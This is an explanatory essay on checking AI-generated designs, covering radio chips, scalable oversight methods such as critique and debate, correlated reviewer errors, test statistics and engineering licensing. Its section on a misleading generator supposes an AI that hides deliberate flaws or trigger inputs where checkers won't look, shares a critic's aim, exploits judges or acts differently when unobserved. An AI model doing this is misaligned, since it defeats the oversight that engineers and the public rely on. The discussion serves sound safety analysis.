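An experienced reviewer usually knows what each part of a design is for and roughly what it should do. Reviewers lack this starting point for some computer-generated designs, which may work well even though nobody can say why. The clearest examples are designs for radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites.

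Engineers normally assemble these chips from familiar pieces, such as coils and capacitors, and adjust them for months. Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, calls the chips "fundamentally handcrafted" in the university's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). In December 2024, his group and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a very different method in *Nature Communications*.

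### The Princeton chips

*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* outlines the method:

1. The researchers divided a small square of chip, 200 to 500 micrometres wide, into a grid of between 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 pixels. Each pixel could be in one of two states.
2. They simulated many of these patterns and trained neural networks to predict from a picture how a pattern would transmit and reflect radio waves.
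3. A program generated 4,000 random patterns, and the networks predicted how each would behave.
4. The program kept the patterns closest to the target, changed them at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeated the process.

A grid of 25 by 25 pixels has 2⁶²⁵ possible patterns, or about 10¹⁸⁸, so the program can try only a tiny fraction of them. It still designed a chip 300 micrometres wide in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The researchers had a few of the designs manufactured, and the chips performed much as the networks had predicted.

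In Princeton's announcement, which appears in Wireless Design Online as *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025), Sengupta says of the AI-generated chip designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He adds that the AI system also produces faulty arrangements and elements that don't work, which human designers have to correct. The announcement doesn't report how often this happens, and the rate can't be inferred from the manufactured chips because they represent only a handful of selected designs.

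A group at the University of Southern California (USC) has since built similar chips without machine learning. Vinay Chenna's algorithm changes one pixel at a time in up to seven layers of metal, runs a full simulation after each change, and keeps the change only if the circuit improves (Gruet, 2026, *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*). Chenna's supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years but can't explain why the algorithm's designs are better than his own.

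Nobody understands why a particular pattern works, but the physics of radio waves is well known, so engineers can still simulate the pattern and measure the finished chip. The missing explanation matters most in conditions that nobody has simulated or measured. An engineer who knows what a coil does can predict roughly how a change in its size will affect the circuit, but with an unexplained pattern they have to simulate or measure again.

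### Judging work beyond the judge's ability

AI safety researchers call the wider problem *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. Radio chips are a fairly easy case because an instrument can measure the signal's strength. Oversight is harder when the supervisor can't follow the design and no quick measurement would show whether it works.

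Methods of oversight are difficult to test, since the supervisor must be out of their depth while somebody else knows the right answer. The *sandwiching* experiment meets both conditions by choosing tasks that experts can do but that non-experts and the AI system can't reliably do alone. For circuits, it might work like this:

1. Experts determine which of 100 amplifier designs will work, and keep their answers secret.
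2. Non-experts judge the designs alone, and so does an AI system.
3. Other non-experts judge them with the AI system's help.
4. The experts grade all the answers.

If the assisted group does better than both the unassisted group and the AI system, the help is useful. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on exam questions and timed reading questions than either the assistant alone or people without it.

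Leike points out that sandwiching still requires experts whom the researchers can trust, so it can't cover tasks that are too hard for everyone. He prefers to plant a flaw in some of the answers, give each evaluator either the original or the flawed version, and compare evaluators with and without AI help. Nobody needs to understand the whole answer, as long as the change definitely made it worse. This method is awkward for the radio chips because changing a pixel may improve the chip, so the researchers would have to simulate every altered design before calling it flawed.

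Suppose an AI system designs a two-stage amplifier and claims that it multiplies a signal's power by at least 80 at every frequency from 24 to 30 gigahertz. An engineer could measure this on a finished chip but wants to know before paying for one. The engineer could split the claim into parts, ask another AI model to criticise it, or have two models debate it.

### Splitting the claim into parts

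The engineer might first check that each stage multiplies the power by at least 10. Multiplying the two results gives at least 100, which is above 80. The engineer doesn't have to understand either stage to do this, but has to assume that the list of parts is complete and that the rule for combining them is correct.

Here the rule is wrong. Engineers usually state a stage's gain for connections that reflect none of the signal, but on the chip, part of the wave bounces back and forth between the stages. The true gain is

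G = G₁G₂ / |1 − r₁r₂|²

where G₁ and G₂ are the gains of the separate stages, and r₁ and r₂ describe how strongly the first stage's output and the second stage's input reflect a wave. A negative value means that the reflected wave is upside down. If r₁ is 0.5 and r₂ is −0.5, the gain is 100 / 1.25², or 64. Both stages meet their targets, but the amplifier fails. An engineer who knows about reflections can add a check for them, but nothing in the two successful checks shows that one is missing.

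Splitting a design into parts can also lead an engineer to reject a good one. In one of Chenna's amplifiers, each stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but the stages together outperform conventional designs. Other generators don't produce separate parts to check. Princeton's system, for example, treats the chip as a single object. According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), the start-up Ricursive Intelligence also optimises a whole chip at once, whereas engineers traditionally divide one into dozens of blocks.

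*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a 2018 training method that splits a hard question into easier ones and builds the training signal from their answers. The most relevant evidence for reviewing designs comes from the cryptographic chip study, in which AI reviewers often missed two known flaws when given the whole design but found them every time when the prompt named the part to examine. The study didn't test whether combining correct verdicts on the parts gives a correct verdict on the whole.

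### Asking an AI critic

With critique, the engineer gives the design and the claim to a second AI model, which either agrees or makes a specific objection. It might object that reflections between the stages reduce the gain to 64 at 27 gigahertz. The engineer can then simulate the amplifier at that frequency, which is much easier than finding the problem alone.

Critic models tested in 2022 and 2024 helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but also reported problems that didn't exist. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems and argued for its answers. A weaker model judged whether each answer was correct, with or without the opinion of a second copy of the strong model acting as a critic.

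In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The judge's missed-flaw rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while its false-alarm rate stayed about the same. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that critique works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two critic–judge pairs that didn't improve. In one of these pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This drop resembles automation bias in people.

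These conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The tasks also had answers that a program could mark, and the researchers say the result may not carry over to vaguer tasks. A company can still test both conditions on old designs by measuring whether the critic beats its engineers and whether the engineers check the critic's objections.

The main objection to critique is that a critic's failure to find a fault is only weak evidence that a design is correct. If the critic also fails to account for reflections, it will accept the gain of 100. In the experiment, critics erred mostly by accepting wrong answers rather than by raising false objections.

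### Debate before a judge

In a debate, one AI model argues that the amplifier performs as claimed and another argues that it doesn't. They can answer each other's points over several rounds, and then the engineer decides which is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when a capable opponent is looking for weaknesses.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and several AI models. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each question had one true and one false answer. Judges chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, some people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer whether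 it was true or false.

| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, debate and a weighted vote of several judges | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate clearly helped people more than listening to one adviser, but their final accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so the improvement mostly measures how well debate corrects misconceptions. Accuracy on related questions rose only from 51% to 58%. The researchers say this shows that the benefit carried over, but their own statistical test gives no evidence that the rise was more than chance.

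It is also unclear how much a debate adds to a single critique. When Elasky and colleagues left out the later rounds of argument, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. In earlier experiments, debate helped most when the judge couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote. An engineer usually has all the design files, so this advantage may be small. A single specific critique takes less work than a debate and is probably a better place to start.

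The strongest objection to debate is that an argument can be wrong without anyone being able to show where. Suppose one model defends the amplifier with a 200-step calculation that gives a gain of 86. The opposing model has high confidence that the calculation is wrong but can't find the mistake. If exactly one step is wrong and the engineer checks ten at random, the engineer has a 5% chance of finding the mistake.

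There may not even be one bad step to find. If the true gain is 64 and every step overstates the result by 0.15%, the error grows to

64 × 1.0015²⁰⁰ ≈ 86

An engineer would accept each step as ordinary rounding. A direct simulation would settle the dispute about this amplifier, but an engineer judging a claim about wear over twenty years may have only the two arguments to judge from.

Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. Elasky and colleagues mention a proposed remedy, prover–estimator debate, in which one model divides the argument into smaller claims and a second model estimates how likely each is to be true. The second model therefore doesn't have to identify the false claim. The idea has theoretical support under certain assumptions, but Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler kind of debate, so their experiments don't show whether it works.

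### A generator that tries to mislead

The discussion so far has assumed that the generator's flaws are accidental. If the generator is instead trying to get a bad design accepted, it will put flaws where the checker is least likely to look. A missed-flaw rate measured on accidental flaws will then be too low, because it averages over flaws that are easy and hard to find, and the generator can choose the hard ones.

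Suppose an AI system supplies 100 calculations with the amplifier and the engineer rechecks ten. If one is wrong by accident, the engineer has about a 10% chance of rechecking it. If the system can predict that the engineer will recheck the calculations with the largest numbers, it can put a deliberate error elsewhere and reduce that chance to zero. Choosing the ten at random after receiving all 100 restores the 10% chance, but that is still a poor chance of catching a single decisive, deliberate error.

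Tests have the same weakness. A digital control circuit could work normally except when it receives one particular 64-bit number, which random tests would almost certainly never try. An accidental fault is much less likely to be so well hidden.

Advice from the generator also becomes less useful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2023 experiment in which people acted as the advisers. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, and an AI adviser could do the same. An independent critic can help, but one built on the same model as the generator may share its aim and not report flaws. A model from another company is safer, though not guaranteed to report them.

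A debater may also learn to exploit the judge's biases, which Carro and colleagues call "judge hacking". They found that in groups of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when they had started out more confident. This gives some reason for concern, because the wrong side may have been more persuasive. The effect reversed in groups of different models, which supports using varied judges.

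The evidence on training AI through debate is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite Wells and colleagues, who found that it improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite Kenton and colleagues, who found that it reduced reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly) compared with a standard method.

Leike also warns that a model might recognise when a task is too hard for people to evaluate and behave differently on it. Good results on designs that people can check would then be weak evidence about designs that they can't.

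Designs that nobody can explain are especially risky if the system generating them is misleading. Once an engineer accepts that nobody knows what most of the pixels do, a harmful group of pixels won't look stranger than the rest. Nothing suggests that this happened with the Princeton or USC chips, whose search programs optimized only for stated electrical targets.

### Designing for easier checking

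Engineers don't have to accept a design just because an AI system produced it. They can restrict the generator to forms that they know how to analyse. For the amplifier, they could require two separate stages with r₁ and r₂ no larger than 0.1 in either direction. If each stage has a gain of 10, the formula then guarantees a total of at least

100 / 1.01² ≈ 98

and checking the parts works after all. The restriction may rule out the best designs, and reducing the reflections may take extra space on the chip. Gruet reports that chip area costs between $5,000 and $200,000 per square millimetre, presumably for a prototype run rather than for each copy. At those prices, an extra tenth of a square millimetre would cost $500 to $20,000.

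A generator restricted to shapes that a factory can make may still produce shapes that nobody can explain. The USC algorithm is restricted in this way. The researchers in Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* also did this by limiting how sharply the shapes in a light-carrying chip could curve, and their mirrors reflected up to 98.5% of the light.

The engineer can also ask for evidence along with the design. This evidence can be very strong for some mathematical claims. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Readers who can't follow the proof can rely on the checking program, as long as the theorem is stated correctly.

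A radio chip can't come with a complete proof of this kind, but the generator could supply simulation files that the engineer can run in another program. The generator could also change each pixel in turn and report the effect on the gain. With 625 pixels and ten minutes per simulation, this would take more than four days on one computer. The results would show which pixels matter and whether a small manufacturing error could ruin the chip. The engineer would also need time to check the evidence.

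Physical tests rely less on anyone being able to explain the design. A company could first make and measure the metal pattern alone, then the whole amplifier, and then a few radios at different temperatures and battery voltages. It could sell a small number of radios before starting full production. An unexplained design needs more of these tests than a familiar one, because the company has less theory for predicting how it behaves between the tested conditions.

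A test chip of 2 square millimetres would cost $10,000 to $400,000 by Gruet's figures, and manufacturing each new version takes time, which could use up much of the time saved in design. According to Infobae, Ricursive's co-founder Anna Goldie said that designing a chip in a week would make custom chips practical for many more uses. That may be true for simple products, but a chip that needs six months of tests would still take more than six months to develop.

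Another option is to add margin. If the reflections can reduce the gain to 64% of its expected value, the engineer can require an expected gain of 125 so that the actual gain is at least 80. The extra gain may require more power, which shortens battery life. For example, if the change lowers the amplifier's efficiency from 30% to 25%, sending a tenth of a watt will take 0.40 watts instead of 0.33. Margin also works only against errors whose size the engineer can estimate, and too much gain can make an amplifier start producing a signal of its own.

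Finally, the company can reject the design and use one that its engineers understand. It then gives up some performance and, by Gruet's figures, spends six months to a year on work that the algorithm does in days or two weeks. Accepting the delay and the lower performance may be sensible for a car radar that has to detect a pedestrian in conditions nobody has tested. It is hard to justify for a wireless speaker, because measurements would probably reveal a fault and the fault would do little harm.

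## Combining checks and estimating the flaws that remain

Even a company that uses only designs its engineers understand will release some flawed ones, because every check misses some flaws. Before release, a design may pass a rule check, a simulation, an AI review and an engineer's review. The company can estimate how many flawed designs pass all four only if it knows how often the checks miss the same flaws.

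### What one pass is worth

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 circuit designs, 100 of them flawed, and an AI reviewer misses 3% of the flawed designs and rejects 15% of the sound ones. These rates are close to the 2.6% and 15.8% that Mahmud measured for OpenAI's o4-mini on short Verilog modules.

| | Reviewer passes | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed designs | 3 | 97 | 100 |
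| Sound designs | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| All designs | 768 | 232 | 1,000 |

Before the review, one design in ten was flawed. Among the designs that pass, 3 in 768 are flawed, or about 0.4%. The review is clearly useful, although more than half of the rejected designs are sound.

The value of a pass also depends on how often the generator produces flawed designs. In the next table, the reviewer's error rates stay the same and only the number of flawed designs changes.

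| Flawed designs in 1,000 | Designs rejected | Share of rejected designs that are flawed | Designs passed | Share of passed designs that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 158 | 6% | 842 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 232 | 42% | 768 | 0.4% |
| 500 | 560 | 87% | 440 | 3.4% |
| 900 | 888 | 98% | 112 | 24% |

The last row is realistic for hard tasks. When Qiu and colleagues had language models design whole circuit boards, the best model got only 8% of them right. A company should therefore have engineers thoroughly examine a random sample of drafts before any other check, to estimate which row applies. It should repeat this when it changes the generator or starts a new type of design.

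### Which check to run first

A design has to pass every check, so the order mostly affects the cost. If a check costs c for each design and rejects a share r of the designs it receives, running check 1 before check 2 costs

c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂

per design, because check 2 receives only the designs that check 1 passed. The total is lowest when the check with the smaller c/r goes first.

Suppose the AI review costs $2 a design and an engineer's review costs $300. If the AI goes first, the engineer sees 768 designs and the total cost is $232,400. If the engineer goes first and rejects 20%, the total is $301,600.

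Checks against fixed rules usually come first, then AI review and simulation, then an engineer's review, and physical tests last. Somebody should review the specification before any of these checks, because a wrong number in it can make them all worthless. The engineer should judge the design before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict, to avoid automation bias.

### Adding a second checker

Now suppose that a second AI reviewer with the same error rates examines the 768 designs. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, a flaw that the first has missed is no harder than any other for the second to find. The expected number of flawed designs that pass both is

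3 × 0.03 = 0.09

or about one in every 11 batches of 1,000. If the second reviewer instead misses half of what the first missed, 1.5 flawed designs pass in every batch, nearly 17 times as many. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, all 3 pass and the second review has found nothing.

The second reviewer's own miss rate is 3% in all three cases, so testing each reviewer separately can't show which case applies. The company has to give both reviewers the same flawed designs and count how many pass both.

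Mahmud's results allow this for one pair of models. Of 114 flawed modules, Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed one, which Haiku also missed. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the chance of this overlap would be 3.5%. But one shared miss is very little evidence that their errors are related, and the true share of flaws that both models miss could be as high as 4.8%.

A second reviewer also raises false alarms. If its false alarms are unrelated to the first reviewer's, it rejects about 115 of the 765 sound designs and at most 3 flawed ones. At best, about one in 40 of the designs it rejects is flawed, so a second reviewer needs a much lower false-alarm rate than the first.

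Another option is to have both reviewers examine every design, with further checks only where they disagree. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 sound and flawed modules and were right about 217 of those. Mahmud proposes simulating the nine on which they disagreed. This takes little simulation but lets through the flaw that both models missed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

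Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams independently write their own programs for the same task. The programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1986 experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of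 another, heavily tested program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Of the 27, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together. The students had worked separately, but they had all faced the same difficult parts of the problem. In a questionnaire, they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts those were.

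Physical systems can also have shared faults. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a system that was supposed to have two spares.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

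The main mistake, which many programs made, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents made this mistake, so changing the language or the company did not reliably prevent it.

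Voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, while groups of three programs that decided by vote averaged 131 failures. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that at least two shared.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that the experiment tested only one aspect of N-version programming, whether separate versions fail independently. Versions that don't fail independently can still be useful, but a company can't calculate how useful by multiplying their error rates.

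### Shared mistakes in language models

Language models have more in common than the students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised the average chance of a fully correct result from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have given.

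Better models don't necessarily make more varied mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

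A reviewer that only passes or rejects designs can be wrong about each design in just one way, so the important question is whether two reviewers are wrong about the same designs. Kim and colleagues' figure doesn't measure this, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

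A larger panel may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but a vote can't identify which one. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because it counted weak and strong models equally.

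Shared mistakes also don't always look doubtful. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were confident about the wrong answers they shared, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

None of these five studies tested engineering reviews, so a company can't use their figures to predict how many flawed circuits will pass two AI reviewers. They do suggest that it is a poor default to assume reviewers miss flaws independently. If half of the flaws that one reviewer misses are ones that no current model recognises, the 1.5 flawed designs that pass two reviewers will also pass ten.

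A company should therefore add a different kind of check, such as a bench test. A bench test doesn't rely on a model's reading of the circuit, so it can expose a flaw that every language model overlooks. Different kinds of checks can still make the same error if they use the same wrong input. For example, a test won't reveal that a design is based on a misreading of the specification if the test is based on the same misreading.

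### Eighty agents and a flaw that did not exist

AI reviewers can share false alarms too. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents examined OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and all wrongly concluded that an attacker could recover secret messages by sending altered copies and watching how the software responded. Ten of the agents had the specific job of reviewing the claim.

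Another agent, which had not seen the earlier discussion, then built OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The attack needed two kinds of altered message to produce different responses, but the responses were identical. The agents had all assumed that any message passing one step of decryption would reveal the real key. But for an altered message, that step produces a wrong key, which fails a later check, so the attacker learns nothing.

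The agents also unanimously made the opposite mistake. They dismissed a real flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, on the grounds that triggering it would take an impractically large file of 174 megabytes. Another agent, instructed to look for a smaller trigger, found one of 4.8 kilobytes.

In Mahmud's study, agreement between two models raised the share of correct verdicts from about 97% to 99%, so Agarwal's conclusion that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself goes too far as a general rule. It is good advice when all the reviewers rely on the same untested assumption. Agarwal's later procedure requires a practical test before anyone reports a security flaw. He also found it useful to add a model from another company, which found errors in 3 of 19 corrections that the original reviewers had approved. His project had one operator and no controlled comparison, so it can't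 show how much each measure helps.

Measuring the voltage on a circuit board is the equivalent of running OpenSSL. If ten AI reviewers agree that a regulator will produce 3.3 volts, an engineer with a prototype and a voltmeter can check in a minute whether it does.

### Estimating the flaws that two reviewers missed

Two reviewers' findings can also provide an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose A and B separately review a large design. A finds 20 real flaws and B finds 15, 12 of which A also found. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 flaws.

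B found 12 of A's 20 flaws, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all flaws, B's 15 are 60% of the total, so the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

and about 2 flaws remain unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish appear in the next catch. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 23 to about 29.

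The method assumes that A's success in finding a flaw has no bearing on whether B finds it. Correlated errors break this assumption and usually make the estimate too low. Suppose the design has 25 ordinary flaws and 10 that neither reviewer can recognise. A could still find 20 flaws and B 15, with 12 in common. The estimate would still be 2 unfound flaws, but the real number would be 12.

Two sessions of the same AI model can give an even more misleading result, because they tend to find the same flaws however many others there are. If each finds 20 flaws and 19 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 19, or about 21. The two sessions have found 21 between them, so by this estimate no flaws remain to be found.

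The estimate can also be too high. If A is an electrical engineer and B a mechanical engineer, they may have few findings in common because they looked for different things. The company should therefore compare reviewers who have the same task but different backgrounds, such as an engineer and an AI model that both check the schematic against the datasheets. It should also remove false alarms before counting the findings.

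A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is a poor reason to stop.

### What a run of clean tests shows

A company may also want to know what it can conclude when a design has passed every test so far. If a design fails in a share p of uses, its chance of passing n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 tests.

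The missile programs had to pass 200 tests, which supports only a claim that they fail in less than 1.5% of cases. Ron and colleagues' worst program passed its 200 tests, then failed in just over 1% of the million cases. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 tests.

The same rule applies to a company's record with AI-generated designs. For the oil-tank bracket, where a falling tank could cost $1 million, the extra chance of a serious flaw had to stay below 0.06%. To show this from experience alone, the company would need about 5,000 AI-designed brackets with no serious flaw, all in use long enough for flaws to appear.

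It also applies to pairs of checkers. If the two reviewers in the example missed flaws independently, together they would miss 0.09% of flawed designs. To show that they miss no more than that, the company would have to give them about 3,300 flawed designs, and at least one reviewer would have to catch each one.

Catastrophic failures can be so rare that measuring their probability by testing would take too long. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A company that ran 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

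Butler and Finelli also show why redundancy doesn't solve this. Suppose three programs vote once a second and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the system has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in any hour. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Confirming that the programs almost never fail together would take as much testing as the company was trying to avoid.

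Even the modest claims hold only if the tests resemble real use and the design stays the same. For example, 300 clean tests in a warm laboratory would not reveal that a circuit fails in the cold. If an AI system changes the design after a failure, the count of clean tests starts again at zero.

### How much evidence to require before release

The evidence a company needs depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do and whether the company could undo it. If a failure is harmless and easy to correct, building the design is often the cheapest test. If a failure could kill someone, the company can't wait for failures to reveal the flaws, and it can't run enough tests to rule them out. It also needs something to limit the harm if every check misses a flaw, such as the steel strap that would catch the oil tank.

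The requirements in this table are a proposal rather than an industry standard.

| Consequence of failure | Reversibility | Evidence required before release |
|---|---|---|
| A wasted part, such as a plastic test bracket | The company can make another within a day | The design passes the automatic rules |
| A faulty batch of prototype circuit boards | The company can correct the boards, but loses money and several weeks | The design also passes the available simulations, an AI review with measured error rates, and an engineer's check of power supplies and connections between groups |
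| Faulty products that inconvenience customers but endanger nobody | The company can repair or recall them at considerable cost | Prototypes also pass bench tests at the limits of temperature and voltage, and a small first batch works for real customers |
| A logic error in a custom chip | The company can't correct the finished chips and has to make new ones | Before manufacture, engineers prove the most important properties, confirm that the tests catch most mutants, and run a separate simulation that the generator never used |
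| Injury or death, as from a bridge or a falling tank | Nobody can undo it | Engineers recalculate the critical loads and strengths from the specification, check every joint and construction stage, test parts beyond their expected loads, and show that a backup or a generous margin would prevent disaster if one part failed |

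## Why a named engineer still approves the design

After a design has passed every planned check, someone still has to decide whether to build it. In the batch of 1,000 circuits, 768 passed the AI reviewer and 3 of those were flawed. Tests can estimate that risk, but whether it is worth taking depends on who could get hurt and what they would gain. It probably is for a wireless speaker and not for a hospital ventilator.

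The person who approves a design accepts the remaining risk on behalf of others, such as drivers who pass under a bridge and never see its calculations. Approval also makes that person answerable for the decision. An engineer can lose a licence or have to defend the decision in court, whereas AI "cannot be held accountable" (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2024).

An engineer with something to lose has a reason to look for flaws, and one with the authority to refuse can stop a bad design. But none of the studies of human review described earlier compared designs with and without a named approver, so they can't show whether having one makes designs safer. The Florida bridge had a named approver and still collapsed.

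### The seal and responsible charge

US states license engineers and architects, who put a personal seal on the documents for buildings, bridges and similar works. Most states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer from licensing, so a circuit board, a chip or the oil-tank bracket usually needs no seal. The manufacturer chooses who approves those designs for production, and it may be liable if a product injures someone.

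A binding rule in North Carolina's administrative code bars engineers from sealing a document unless they were in *responsible charge* of the work. They must direct the work and have the authority to change or reject it, both during the work and at the end. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, which licenses engineers in the state, explains how to follow the rule in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The board says engineers who use AI should verify the data they give it, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

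Being able to reproduce the output is a demanding condition. An engineer can recalculate one AI-designed beam by hand. But if an AI system has sized every beam in a building through hundreds of simulations, the engineer could confirm that the frame is strong enough and still might not have chosen the same sizes. The guidelines leave unclear whether checking the strength would be enough.

For architects, the equivalent term is *responsible control*. The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB) defines it as having ultimate authority over the design decisions and the knowledge to oversee them. Wyoming's administrative code includes NCARB's *Rules of Conduct*, which allow architects to seal their own work, work by people under their responsible control and, after a review, work by another architect registered in the same jurisdiction. An AI system is neither a person nor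 a registered architect, so its output presumably has to count as the architect's own work.

### An ethics opinion on AI-generated plans

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) judges cases against the society's code. One case, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", whose mentor had retired and could no longer review their work. Engineer A used AI to draft a report on a pollutant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. They checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

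The board concluded that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge of the plans before sealing them. It also found Engineer A's work on the report partly unethical, because Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary citations. The board did not object to the use of AI as such.

Under the opinion, the engineer must also take part in developing the design. NSPE's definition of responsible charge excludes an engineer who only reviews finished drawings, so one who joins after the AI system has finished would not qualify, however carefully they read the drawings. The board compares AI to an engineering intern, whose supervising engineer sets limits, questions proposals and makes sure to understand the result.

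The board is less clear about whether engineers must tell clients that they used AI. In its discussion, it says AI's large contribution warranted disclosure, but it concludes that Engineer A had no duty to disclose unless the contract required it. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that the opinions are not legal advice. They don't change licensing law, although a licensing board may reach the same conclusion under its own rules.

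### Positions that advise and rules that bind

Most American positions on AI are advisory. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are licensing boards, adopted one at its annual meeting (NCEES, 2025). It calls for independent checks of AI output and clear records of methods, data and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors included the full text in a letter to its licensees, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), and told them that Idaho has not adopted the position into law or rule. But NCEES asks its member boards to write their own guidelines or rules, so some of this advice may become binding.

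In 2024, NCARB said that any new regulation must keep the architect in responsible control (Building Enclosure, *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture*). It also opposed limits on technology that helps architects protect the public, and declined to judge particular AI tools. The Interorganizational Council on Regulation (ICOR), which brings together NCARB, NCEES and two other regulatory organizations, approved a joint statement in January 2026. ICOR holds that AI can support professional judgement but not replace it, according to CLARB's *Highlights from the January 2026 ICOR Leadership Meeting* (2026).

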